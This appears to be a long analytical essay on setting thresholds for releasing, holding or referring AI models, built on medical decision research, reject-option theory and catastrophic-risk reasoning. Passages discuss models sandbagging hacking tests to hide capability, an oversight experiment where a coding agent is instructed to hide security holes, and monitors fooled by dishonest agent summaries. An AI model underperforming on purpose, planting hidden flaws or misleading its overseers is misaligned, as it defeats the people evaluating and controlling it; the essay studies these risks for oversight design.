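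A common mistake is to use the curve to choose the action probability. The net benefit of the evaluation is higher when K is 1,000 than when it is 50 because the same false alarms count for less, but that is no reason to adopt a K of 1,000. Vickers and colleagues advise deciding first which action probabilities are reasonable, then comparing the tests over that range. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which applies the method to screening for opioid misuse, uses a range from 5% to 50%. That would be the wrong range for a developer with a K of 50, whose action probability is below 2%.

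### Where doctors draw the line

According to de Rooij and colleagues, most doctors say they would not treat a patient for tuberculosis if the probability of the disease is below 20–50%, while calculations based on expected outcomes put the threshold at about 2–3%. If experienced doctors' intuition can be this far from the calculated threshold, developers may not be able to trust their own intuition either.

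In a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, the average intuitive threshold for treatment was 52.5%. The threshold calculated from their own estimates of the harms was 2.8%, almost the same as the 2.7% calculated from published figures. They seem to have known the risks reasonably well but combined them differently from the formula. To justify a threshold of 52.5%, the harm of treating a healthy person would have to be about 38 times their estimate.

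Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, tested whether people follow the calculation when someone explains it to them. They gave 41 participants, nearly all practising doctors, three cases of a possible clot in the lung and three of a possible relapse of leukaemia. The instructions stated the probability above which treatment was justified, and 71% said they understood formal decision analysis. Fewer participants chose to treat when the benefits were smaller relative to the harms, as the theory predicts. But in the cases with the smallest relative benefits, only 39% (lung clot) and 20% (leukaemia) made the choice that followed from the calculation.

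In all six cases, the share of doctors who agreed with the calculation equals the share who chose treatment, which implies that the calculation always recommended treatment. The study could therefore detect undertreatment but not overtreatment. The leukaemia cases also gave no explicit probability of relapse, and most participants had never treated the disease, so some may have disagreed with the calculation about the probability rather than the threshold.

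Thresholds also differ between countries. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015), in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, gave 200 clinicians imaginary patients with randomly varied probabilities of disease. American doctors began testing for influenza at a probability of 4.5%, and Swiss doctors at 32%. For acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart), the Americans accepted the diagnosis without further tests at 76% and the Swiss at 58%. Several other differences could have been due to chance, and the scenarios for two other diseases gave no clear results.

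The study did not calculate optimal thresholds, so these figures don't show which country's doctors were closer to the optimum. Ebell and colleagues suggest that differences between the health systems may explain the different thresholds. If tests cost less or missed diagnoses have worse consequences in one country, both sets of thresholds could be right. In both countries the testing band was wider for acute coronary syndrome than for influenza. Ebell and colleagues consider this sensible because a wrong diagnosis does more harm with acute coronary syndrome.

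### Why the thresholds differ

One explanation is regret. A doctor may feel worse about harming a healthy patient with a drug than about failing to treat a sick one. Including costs and regret raised the calculated threshold in the Rwandan study from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below 52.5%. In a larger study of 242 professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, including them lowered the calculated threshold slightly, from 2.9% to 2.0%, while the professionals' intuitive threshold was 25%. So regret can explain at most part of the gap.

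Djulbegovic and colleagues found that a "dual-processing" model, which combines the calculated threshold with an intuitive one based on regret, predicted their participants' choices better overall. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they fitted the intuitive part to each participant's own ratings of the benefits and harms. In the lung-clot case with the largest relative benefits, the model matched 73% of the choices, while the plain calculation matched 100%. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* extends the idea to testing. Under this model, a doctor who relies entirely on intuition has no use for a test, because the test only changes a probability that the doctor ignores.

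Poor estimates of probability may contribute too. In *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, Boland and Lehmann (2010) note that doctors estimate the required probabilities badly, and therefore infer thresholds from the treatments doctors recommend.

A threshold can be miscalculated by counting the same risk twice. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a drug that reduces the risk of a second blood clot from 7.1% to 1.3% but causes major bleeding in 4.8% of patients. If "disease" means having a second clot, the 7.1% risk is already the probability of disease, so it should not also be included in the benefit of treatment. Including it gives an absurd threshold of 83%. The threshold should be the risk of a second clot above which the drug is justified. If a clot and a major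 bleed are equally bad, that risk is 5.9%, so a patient with a 7.1% risk should take the drug. For patients who consider a bleed three quarters as bad as a clot, the threshold is 4.4%.

This error can't explain the tuberculosis results, because correcting it lowers the calculated threshold, and the calculated thresholds for tuberculosis were already far below doctors' intuitive ones.

An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. If "dangerous" means that a model could help someone make a pathogen, the cost of a miss should be discounted for the chance that nobody will use it that way. But if "dangerous" means that the model will lead to an attack, the prior already includes that chance, and discounting the cost as well would count it twice. With a one-in-ten chance of misuse, this would make K ten times too small.

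The threshold formula is meant for working out what doctors should do, given their aims and beliefs, so doctors acting differently doesn't refute it. A large gap between their behaviour and the formula's result is still a reason to check the inputs. If reviewers at an AI company resist a calculated threshold, they may know of a harm the calculation omits, such as the damage to users who depend on the model. The company can include that harm in H or B and calculate again. If nobody can name such a harm or point to an error in the probabilities, the company has a better case for following the calculation.

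Developers also can't assume that their intuitions err in the same direction as those of doctors deciding whether to treat tuberculosis. Reluctance to cause harm by acting may lead those doctors to treat less often than the calculation recommends, although overtreatment is the more common problem in American medicine as a whole, according to the 2014 study by Djulbegovic and colleagues. The same reluctance may make a developer too cautious if it regards releasing a model as the active step, but may lead it to hold back too few models if it regards release as normal and a hold as the intervention.

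## Abstaining and referring the case to a reviewer

A developer can refer the case to a reviewer, such as an outside expert or a more capable model, instead of running another test. C. K. Chow studied this option in 1957 for machines that recognise written characters, which could reject a character instead of guessing. He returned to it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In his model, each rejection has a fixed cost, for example because someone has to read the character by hand. The machine should reject a character when the expected cost of its best guess is higher than the cost of rejection.

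### Two cutoffs

Suppose that reviewers are always right and that correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the probability of danger, the three options have these expected costs:

pass: p × C(miss)

alarm: (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

refer: C(review)

Referring costs less than passing when p is above C(review) / C(miss), and less than raising the alarm when p is below 1 − C(review) / C(false alarm). The developer should refer the cases between these two cutoffs and decide the others itself. Such cases exist only if

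C(review) < C(miss) × C(false alarm) / [C(miss) + C(false alarm)]

The right side is the most a perfect test can be worth, which is 0.98 in the worked example. If both errors cost 1, it equals 1/2. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) explain in *Learning with Rejection* that this limit holds because a random guess costs at most 1/2 on average.

Suppose a review costs 0.2 in the worked example, where a miss costs 50 and a false alarm costs 1. The developer should then pass models with a probability of danger below 0.4%, raise the alarm for those above 80%, and refer the rest. For a test with a separation d' of 2 and a base rate of 1%, these cutoffs correspond to scores of 0.54 and 3.99. The table shows the results for 10,000 models.

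| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Reviews | Expected cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single cutoff, no reviews | 26 | 890 | 0 | 0.217 |
| Refer every model | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0.200 |
| Two cutoffs | 7 | Fewer than 1 | 3,011 | 0.096 |

When review is cheap and reliable, it almost replaces the alarm. The developer holds back only two or three models without a review, and the reviewers find about 90 of the 100 dangerous models.

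Chow's 1970 paper also shows how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rate. Suppose a system refers every case where its best guess has more than a 10% chance of being wrong, then lowers that limit slightly and refers another 1% of cases. Its best guess had about a 10% chance of being wrong in each of these extra cases, so the error rate falls by about 0.1 percentage points. If the system's probabilities are accurate, adding up such steps gives the error rate of the remaining decisions without anyone checking them.

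### When reviewers make mistakes

If reviewers are fallible, the expected cost of referral is

C(review) + p × miss rate × C(miss) + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × C(false alarm)

A referral is then equivalent to another test with the reviewer's error rates, and the same two thresholds apply. In the next table, the cost of a review stays at 0.2.

| Reviewer's miss rate | Reviewer's false-alarm rate | Refer between |
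|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.4% and 80% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.55% and 12.6% |
| 30% | 30% | 1.4% and 3.2% |
| 40% | 40% | Never |

Even a good reviewer's mistakes lower the upper cutoff sharply, because a clean review may be wrong and so isn't enough to justify passing a very suspicious model. The developer should hold such models back without review unless the reviewer is extremely reliable.

Chow's model requires only a fixed cost per referral, whereas the theory of testing also requires the reviewer's error rates. A fixed cost is simpler, but it can't represent a fallible reviewer accurately, because the full cost of a referral then varies with the probability of danger. For the reviewer in the second row, it is 0.30 when that probability is 1% and 2.7 when it is 50%.

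Reviewers may also do worse on referred cases than on others, because a system refers the cases that are hard for it to classify. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, two simple models decided whether to keep donated kidneys in the normal allocation sequence. They referred 1,393 of 21,574 kidneys, or 6.5%, because both models had low confidence or their decisions conflicted. A more complex model stood in for the reviewer. It was correct on 70.4% of the referred kidneys, compared with 85.3% of those on which the simple models agreed with high confidence. Its error rates on the referred kidneys were about 30% in both directions, as in the third row of the table. An operator that measures its reviewers' accuracy on a random sample could therefore overestimate their accuracy on referred cases and refer far too many.

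### Cases that nobody reviews

Referring a case leaves open what happens to it until a reviewer responds. If a model waits six months for a review, the developer has in effect delayed its release by six months. If an agent's action goes ahead when nobody responds within a minute, the operator has in effect approved it.

Suppose reviewers are always right but never get to 10% of the cases referred to them. If the operator lets those cases go ahead, the effect is the same as a 10% miss rate, and the upper cutoff falls from 80% to about 13%. If the operator blocks them, the upper cutoff falls only to 78% and the lower one rises from 0.4% to 0.6%. When K is high, blocking is the better default.

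*An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) derives the two cutoffs between which a case is rejected as points on the ROC curve, and applies them to a neural network that diagnoses diabetes. Tortorella tried seven sets of costs, with the cost of a rejection fixed at 12.5. Among the three sets where rejection was worthwhile, quadrupling the cost of both errors raised the share of diabetic patients whose cases were rejected from 15% to 70%.

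With the other four sets of costs, the network should never reject a patient. But Tortorella credits correct diagnoses with a benefit of up to 400 and rejections with none. His calculation therefore leaves out any benefit from a later diagnosis, although he describes the cost of rejection as the cost of having another system classify the patient again. If that second diagnosis were always right and brought the usual benefit, rejection could be worthwhile with all seven sets of costs.

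### The price of a scarce reviewer

An operator with too few reviewers to check every case has to choose which ones to refer. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) shows that the best rule under a cap on the share of cases referred is also the best rule for some fixed cost per referral. Limited capacity therefore acts like a cost per referral, which may be much higher than the reviewer's wage. The next table uses the test, base rate and error costs from the worked example, and assumes that reviewers are always right and can check 1,000 cases a month.

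| Cases per month | Share referred | Price of a review | Refer between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 30% | 0.20 | 0.4% and 80% |
| 5,000 | 20% | 0.38 | 0.8% and 62% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.84 | 1.7% and 16% |
| 20,000 | 5% | 0.96 | 1.9% and 4.1% |

With 2,500 cases, the reviewers have time to spare, so each review costs only the work it takes. As more cases arrive, the referral band narrows around the action probability of 1.96%. With 10,000 cases, one more review would reduce expected error costs by 0.84 and cost only 0.2, so the operator should hire more reviewers.

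A busier operator also blocks more cases without review. With 20,000 cases a month, it blocks every case with a probability of danger above 4.1%, and most of the cases just above that cutoff are safe. Reviewers see borderline cases instead of the most suspicious ones. The earlier advice to check the highest scores first applies when unchecked actions go ahead. Here the operator blocks high-scoring cases anyway, so reviewing them can only prevent false alarms.

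If many cases share a score, as on a ten-point scale, review capacity may run out partway through the group with that score. The operator can then refer a random part of the group. *MOBA* (2019) notes that capping referrals has a practical advantage because the operator needs to know only the costs of the errors. Tortorella's method also requires the costs of rejections and correct decisions.

### Which cases to refer

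Chow's rule requires no information about a case except the true probability of danger, which many classifiers can only approximate. Cortes and colleagues show that when the class of possible classifiers is restricted, the best cases to refer may not be those where the classifier is least confident. In their example, the classifier is a single cutoff on one measurement, and all the cases worth referring lie at one end of the scale, away from the cutoff.

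Something similar could happen with AI models that deliberately underperform. Suppose safe models usually solve 20 to 40 of 80 hacking tasks and dangerous ones usually solve more than 40. Models that solve fewer than 20 are mostly weak and safe, but some are dangerous and hiding their ability. If both errors are equally bad, the best single cutoff is 40. A developer that refers only the scores nearest 40 will send reviewers easy cases and confidently pass the models below 20, whose safety is more doubtful. Cortes and colleagues therefore train the referral rule as a separate function alongside the classifier, and report that this does notably better than the best existing method based on confidence.

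In the kidney system, each simple model acts only if the whole 99% confidence interval for its estimate lies on one side of the action threshold. This rule refers cases where the probability is uncertain, while Chow's refers cases where the outcome is uncertain, even if the probability is known exactly. With unlimited data, the intervals would shrink and the kidney system would refer almost nothing, although many of its decisions would still be wrong. Referring so few cases makes sense if reviewers have the same information as the models, but not if they can find out more.

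The kidney system may also have referred too few cases. When only one of its simple models made a confident prediction, the system used that prediction. This happened for 14.2% of kidneys, and the prediction was correct for only 57% or 61% of them, depending on which model made it. The more complex model was correct for 66% and 65% of the same kidneys, respectively. Referring these kidneys to it would have reduced the loss by 0.063 or 0.045 per kidney, on a scale where wrongly keeping a kidney in sequence is a loss of 1. Referral would have been worthwhile if each review added less loss than that.

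### Setting a target instead of a cost

An operator that can't quantify the loss from referring a case can instead limit the average error among the cases the system decides itself, and let it decide as many as possible within that limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) derives the optimal rule for this.

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) applies a similar limit to automatic systems with no reviewer to refer cases to. A filter for harmful requests, for example, blocks every uncertain case. The operator sets a budget for the share of allowed requests that are harmful. Messoudi and Mansar tested three ways of choosing the threshold on 47 combinations of models and data sets, with budgets from 5% to 50%.

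| Method | Results over budget | Average excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the model's probabilities | 42.0% | 7.1 |
| Fit the threshold to labelled examples | 51.7% | 1.2 |
| Accept only statistically certified thresholds | 7.8% | 0.1 |

The second method goes over budget about half the time because it chooses a threshold that only just meets the budget on the examples, but the excess is usually small. The third method accepts a threshold only if results as good as those on the examples would be unlikely if the true risk were above the budget. With a budget of 5%, it certified a threshold for only 10 of the 47 combinations. In the other 37, the system would have to take the cautious action every time. Even with no errors among the examples, certifying a 5% budget takes at least 45 allowed examples, and a 0.1% budget would take 2,302.

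A budget of this kind can permit decisions that don't minimize expected cost. Suppose a filter allows 900 requests with a 1% probability of harm and 100 with a 40% probability. On average 4.9% are harmful, which is within a 5% budget. But if a miss costs K = 50 times as much as a false alarm, blocking the 100 riskier requests would add an expected cost of 60 from false alarms and avoid 2,000 from misses. If only 1% of all requests are harmful, a filter that allows everything also meets the budget. By contrast, between 44% and 67% of cases were positive in the data sets Messoudi and Mansar used.

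In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the threshold while the system is running. An AI agent proposes several actions, including a cautious default such as deferring the task, and rates how useful each would be. Weaker models also score every action. For each action, the system adds up how far these models' scores differ from their scores for the default, multiplies the total by a caution weight, and subtracts the result from the usefulness rating. It then chooses the action with the highest remainder.

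The caution weight rises after a harmful action and falls after a harmless one. With a target harm rate of 5%, one harmful action raises the weight as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. Over time, this keeps the harm rate at or below the target, even if an adversary chooses the order of the tasks. The guarantee holds only if the default is always harmless and the system learns whether each action did harm.

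In one experiment, a coding agent worked on 300 real software problems. Its most useful solution had a 30% chance of serving a secret harmful aim. The other solutions were safe, and the system could also defer the task.

| Target | Harmful solutions used, share of tasks | Harmful attempts caught | Tasks deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.3% | 78.7% | 66.5% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 63.3% | 46.7% |
| 15% | 15.7% | 46.3% | 34.3% |
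| 20% | 19.5% | 32.8% | 21.1% |

The harm rates stayed close to the targets, but the system deferred many tasks to keep them there. An attempt counts as caught if the system deferred the task or chose a safe solution. At the 5% target, the figures imply that the system deferred at least 61% of the tasks with no harmful attempt and at most 79% of those with one, so it met the target mainly by deferring most tasks rather than by recognising the harmful ones. Tightening the target from 20% to 5% meant deferring about 3.4 more tasks for each harmful solution avoided, so the stricter target is worthwhile only if using a harmful solution is more than about 3.4 times as bad as deferring a task.

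A more realistic version gave the agent tools and asked it to hide security holes in half of its most thorough solutions. The default was now a quick solution that was always safe. With a 5% target, the system used a harmful solution in 5.0% of tasks and solved 14.3% of the problems. Always choosing the default solved 12.0%, while always choosing the most thorough solution solved 29.0% but was harmful in 55.0% of tasks. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because the system becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong.

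## When a missed catastrophe costs far more than a false alarm

If a single miss could kill millions of people, a developer has to set its threshold before anything goes wrong. In that case K, the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm, may be in the thousands or millions.

As K grows, the likelihood-ratio threshold falls in inverse proportion to it, but the cutoff on the score falls only with ln(K)/d'. In the worked example, where the prior is 1% and the separation d' is 2, each tenfold increase in K lowers the cutoff by 1.15.

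| K | Likelihood-ratio threshold | Cutoff | Safe models held | Dangerous models caught | Expected cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.98 | 1.34 | 9% | 74.5% | 0.217 |
| 500 | 0.198 | 0.19 | 42% | 96.5% | 0.596 |
| 5,000 | 0.0198 | −0.96 | 83% | 99.85% | 0.900 |
| 50,000 | 0.00198 | −2.11 | 98% | 99.998% | 0.983 |

Holding back every model without testing it costs 0.99 per model, if a false alarm costs 1. The test lowers that cost by only 9% when K is 5,000, and by less than 1% when K is 50,000.

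A test with normally distributed scores never becomes completely useless, because a low enough score is very strong evidence of safety. But real tests have blind spots, and if 5% of dangerous models score exactly like safe ones, the likelihood ratio can't fall below 0.05, however low the score. When K is 5,000, the developer should hold back any model whose likelihood ratio is above about 0.02. That now includes every model, even the 17% of safe ones that the developer would have released without the blind spot.

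### When no test result can justify release

Suppose the strongest clean result a test can give divides the odds of danger by 20. With a 1% prior, the odds fall from 1 to 99 to 1 to 1,980. Release has the lower expected cost only if the odds are below 1 to K, so if K is above 1,980, the alarm is right whatever the test shows. In general, a clean result can justify release only if K is below

prior odds of safety / likelihood ratio of the strongest clean result

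The table gives this limit for different priors.

| Strongest clean result divides the odds by | 20% prior | 1% prior | 0.1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 198 | 1,998 |
| 20 | 80 | 1,980 | 19,980 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 99,000 | 999,000 |

The factor of 2 in the first row is what Shlegeris thought red-teaming might provide against scheming.

A developer whose K is above the limit can look for stronger evidence. With a 1% prior and a K of 5,000, a clean result must divide the odds of danger by at least 50.5, so the tests can miss at most 2% of dangerous models. To show that the miss rate is this low, the developer must run the tests on about 150 dangerous stand-ins and catch every one. For a K of 50,000, the developer needs about 1,500.

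A developer that will take precautions with almost every model has a strong reason to look for precautions that cost less than a full hold. Suppose that restricting a model to vetted users costs 0.1 and prevents 99% of the harm. If K is 5,000 and a clean result has lowered the odds to 1 to 1,980, the expected cost is 2.52 for full release, 1.00 for a hold and 0.13 for restricted release.

If the developer can find neither better evidence nor a cheaper precaution, it should hold back every model of that kind. More tests of the same sort would waste money unless they help make the model safer.

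### Can detection keep up with the stakes?

In *Removable Defects*, Qian (2026) argues that the number of observations needed to detect danger grows only with the logarithm of the stakes. Qian considers a specialised agent that uses a detector to decide whether to act on a task or refer it elsewhere. If acting on the wrong task causes a loss L, the detector's miss rate must shrink in proportion to 1/L to keep the expected loss from growing with L. By the Chernoff–Stein lemma, the miss rate can fall exponentially with the number of independent observations, at a fixed false-alarm rate. Doubling L therefore requires only a fixed number of additional observations.

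The test in the worked example misses 24% of dangerous models when the false-alarm rate is fixed at 10%. At the same overall false-alarm rate, combining three independent tests of that quality reduces the share missed to 1.5%. Five tests reduce it to 0.07% and seven to 0.003%. Adding two tests is enough to compensate for stakes about 20 times as high.

But a blind spot shared by the tests would still limit how far the miss rate can fall. Qian proves an extreme case, in which a detector sees only a simplified view where fatal tasks look exactly like safe ones, so it must let both through at the same rate. Suppose that up to 1% of tasks are fatal, acting on a safe task gains 1, acting on a fatal one loses L, and a referral costs 1. Once L exceeds 199, the agent's best policy is to refer every task. An L of 199 corresponds to a cost ratio K of 99, which equals the prior odds of safety and is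 the limit for a test with a likelihood ratio of 1. A monitor that reads only an agent's own summaries would be just as useless if honest and dishonest agents wrote identical summaries.

Training a detector and checking that it works also cost much more than running it. Qian calculates that the number of labelled fatal examples required grows roughly in proportion to L even if one of the available detectors never misses, and with the square of L otherwise. These examples must come from history, simulations or other people's failures, because a well-run system stops producing them. Qian treats this as a one-time cost, spread over the detector's working life. That is reasonable for a monitor that checks millions of actions, but much less so for a developer that judges a few models a year.

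The analysis assumes that an adversary moves only once and that tasks arrive independently, which leaves out disasters that come in clusters. Qian also recommends capping the loss, for example by limiting what an agent can spend, because any fixed miss rate becomes ruinous if losses can grow without limit. A developer has no similar way to cap the damage from weights it has published.

### How large K really is

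K can be modest even when a miss would be a catastrophe, because it also depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Suppose a missed danger would kill a million people on average, and a false alarm would delay medical research, leading to 200 deaths. K is then 5,000. If the delay would lead to 20,000 deaths, K is only 50.

The cost of a false alarm grows with the length of the hold. Suppose K is 5,000 when a six-month hold is long enough to find and fix any danger. If the hold had to last ten years instead, and holding a safe model for that long cost 20 times as much, K would fall to 250. That is below 1,980, so a clean result would justify release. A developer that keeps renewing a six-month hold without learning anything may end up bearing the cost of a ten-year hold.

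As before, K is ten times lower if rivals would cause 90% of the harm anyway, so 5,000 becomes 500 and a clean result could again justify release. Nordhaus (2010) argues similarly in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that the very worst asteroid impacts are irrelevant to the choice of policy if no policy can prevent them. But K would be higher if a developer holding back its model would persuade rivals to do the same, because an alarm would then prevent harm from their models too.

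### Irreversible decisions and the value of waiting

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that irreversible decisions have an easily overlooked drawback. Someone who builds on wild land, for example, can't use later information about how valuable the wild land was. If such information is likely to arrive, waiting can be best even when building now has a higher expected value than never building.

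In a variant of the original worked example, the prior is still 1% and K is still 50, but the developer has no test yet. It will learn for certain in six months whether the model is dangerous, and waiting costs 0.1.

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 0.50 |
| Never release the model | 0.99 |
| Wait six months, then decide | 0.10 |
| Release now on the developer's own servers, and withdraw if dangerous | 0.025 |

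The last row assumes that the developer would notice the danger and withdraw the model after 5% of the harm had occurred. The developer should release now if it can withdraw the model later, but wait if it can only release the model by publishing the weights. Both cases have the same prior and the same eventual harm from a dangerous model that nobody stops.

Waiting has this value only if the developer learns something in the meantime. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, since people who die while a useful model is on hold can't benefit from it.

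*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that because an existential catastrophe could never be undone, the burden of proof is sharply asymmetric, and researchers should examine every safety claim as though it were false. It also argues that the evidence required should increase with the severity and irreversibility of a possible failure. The threshold rule supports this, but the evidence it requires also depends on the prior and the cost of a false alarm. If two models could do the same irreversible harm, the one that is more useful and less likely to be dangerous needs less evidence before release.

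### When tiny probabilities decide

Suppose a decision-maker minimises expected cost, outcomes can be arbitrarily bad, and even far-fetched catastrophes have a probability above zero. As the possible harm grows, so does K, the cost of a missed catastrophe divided by the cost of a false alarm. The probability needed to justify an alarm, 1/(1 + K), therefore approaches zero, so for any probability above zero, some catastrophe is bad enough to justify the alarm. Philosophers call this fanaticism. It affects real decisions if, as imaginable catastrophes get worse, their probabilities fall more slowly than the harm grows.

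In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) describes an unarmed mugger who asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal thinks the chance of getting back ten times the money is perhaps 1 in 1,000, which is too low to justify the trade. When the mugger offers 2,000 times the money, Pascal thinks he is much less likely to keep the promise. The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness, and offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for money worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal puts the probability that he will keep this promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is about 99 happy days, so Pascal hands over his wallet.

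Pascal could resist the earlier offer because the probability he assigned to the mugger paying fell as the promised sum rose. The mugger avoids this by asking for the probability before naming the amount. Pascal could reply that his probability will always fall at least as fast as the promise grows, but he would need a reason to believe that. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the magic with plausible facts about the long-term future and tiny but realistic chances that everyday actions will affect it.

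The economist Martin Weitzman reached a related result, the dismal theorem, in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Past data contain little information about extreme events, so someone who has to estimate how widely outcomes vary should give extremes more probability than someone who already knows. This produces a distribution with a "fat tail", in which probabilities fall more slowly than exponentially. If each further loss also hurts more, without limit, as people approach having nothing, the expected benefit of saving one more unit of wealth for the future is infinite. Weitzman gets a finite answer by putting a value on the survival of civilisation, but the answer then depends heavily on that value.

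A developer could have the same difficulty with K. Suppose that 80% of dangerous models would do as much harm as 10 false alarms, and that each tenfold increase in harm is a fifth as likely. Each step then adds twice as much to K as the one before. If the worst possible harm equals a million false alarms, K is about 500. If it equals a billion, K is about 4,100. With a 1% prior, a clean result that divides the odds by 20 would justify release in the first case but not in the second. The two cases differ only in harms that fewer than one dangerous model in 10,000 would do.

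Nordhaus replies that fat tails alone are not enough for the dismal theorem. In a simplified version, the probability density of a very low level of consumption c is proportional to cᵏ, and the loss of utility is proportional to c^(1−α). A smaller k means a fatter tail, and a larger α means stronger aversion to risk. The expected loss is finite if k + 2 is greater than α, so it is finite when k is 1.5 and α is 2.5, but infinite when k is 1 and α is 3.5.

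Nordhaus also considers the theorem's treatment of losses unrealistic. It implies that people should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the probability of impact is 1 in 10^1,000,000. He also found that the tails in records of past economic disasters were not fat enough for the theorem to apply. That is only weak evidence about AI, because AI caused none of those disasters.

He suggests a useful check, using the example of how far from an earthquake fault people should be allowed to build. If planners consider rarer and rarer earthquakes and the best distance settles, they can ignore the even rarer ones. If it keeps growing, from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, no best policy exists. A developer can do the same by adding rarer harms to K and seeing whether its decision changes.

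### The case for fanaticism

Some philosophers accept the conclusion. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, first compares saving one life for certain with saving ten billion with a probability of 99.9999%. The second option seems better, and it seems better still to accept another equally small reduction in probability in return for saving vastly more lives. After about 14 million such steps, the probability of saving anyone is below one in a million. If each option is better than the one before it, the last must be better than the first. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must hold that, at some point, no increase in the number of lives saved could make up for even a minuscule loss of probability.

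Wilkinson concedes that this may be worth accepting, but also argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to worse problems. For example, the ranking of two options would sometimes depend on remote events that neither option affects, such as events in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson also doubts the intuition that fanaticism is absurd, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

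### Limiting the stakes or the risk

One way to avoid fanaticism is to put an upper limit on how bad an outcome can be. If no harm counts for more than a million false alarms, then K can't exceed a million, and a developer can release any model with a probability of danger below one in a million. But additional deaths hardly count near the limit. If four billion deaths already come close to it, preventing eight billion deaths is worth hardly more than preventing four billion. The limit can also determine the decision, as it did when the worst possible harm rose from a million false alarms to a billion.

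Others propose ignoring very small probabilities. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that a person lives only once and makes too few decisions for such small risks to average out. Wilkinson replies that the state of the world depends on a great many people's decisions, so the averages matter morally. They matter for AI agents too, because agents can take a great many actions. If an operator ignores risks below one in a million, and each of its agents' actions has a one-in-two-million chance of causing a catastrophe, it should expect five catastrophes in ten million actions. The operator can avoid this by judging all the actions together, but then it has to decide whether to include one day's actions, one company's or the whole industry's.

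Regulators often cap the risk instead. Navaie gives the example of commercial aviation, where the design target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours. Navaie says regulators can't simply apply this number to AI, which lacks the accident statistics, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions that make such a target meaningful. A cap also ignores benefits. With a limit of one in a million, a developer could release a useless model whose risk was just below the limit, but not a model that would save millions of lives but whose risk was just above it. Risk also adds up across models, so 1,000 releases a year at that limit would carry a total risk of about 0.1% a year.

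*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the problem of tiny probabilities isn't relevant to AI at present, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. This is right about the worked example. Holding back a model with a 1% probability of danger when K is 5,000 is an ordinary precaution, and neither capping K at a million nor ignoring one-in-a-million risks would change the decision. But the calculated probability may be tiny for a single action by an agent, or for a model that has passed many tests.

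### When the calculation may be wrong

A calculated probability of catastrophe is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability as

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the full probability is just over one in a million. Almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

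When the calculated risk is one in a billion, allowing for errors in the calculation raises the estimate. A flaw could mean that the true risk is even lower, but nearly every alternative value is higher. For a calculated risk of 10%, the same correction would hardly matter.

A 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Experts also make errors when they know the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

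Physicists have calculated such risks for particle colliders. One influential analysis put the risk that a collider at Brookhaven would destroy the Earth below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Five years after the collider began running, other researchers found that the analysis had wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. The corrected estimate was less than one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion was still true despite the flaw.

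*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. Nobody could be sure enough of a calculation to justify acting on that number. Ord and colleagues calculate that if the acceptable limit is 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument has a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They consider it too bold to assume this without further argument. A physicist could answer that a flaw in a safety argument is not itself a reason to expect a disaster.

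The probability of disaster given a flaw is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. For tests of an AI model, the prior is a natural estimate, because a worthless test leaves the probability unchanged. If the prior is 1%, a set of clean results may appear to lower it to one in a billion. But if there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the whole set is worthless, the probability is about 1 in 100,000. A developer with a K of 5,000 can still release the model, since its action probability is 1 in 5,001, but a developer with a K above about 100,000 can't.

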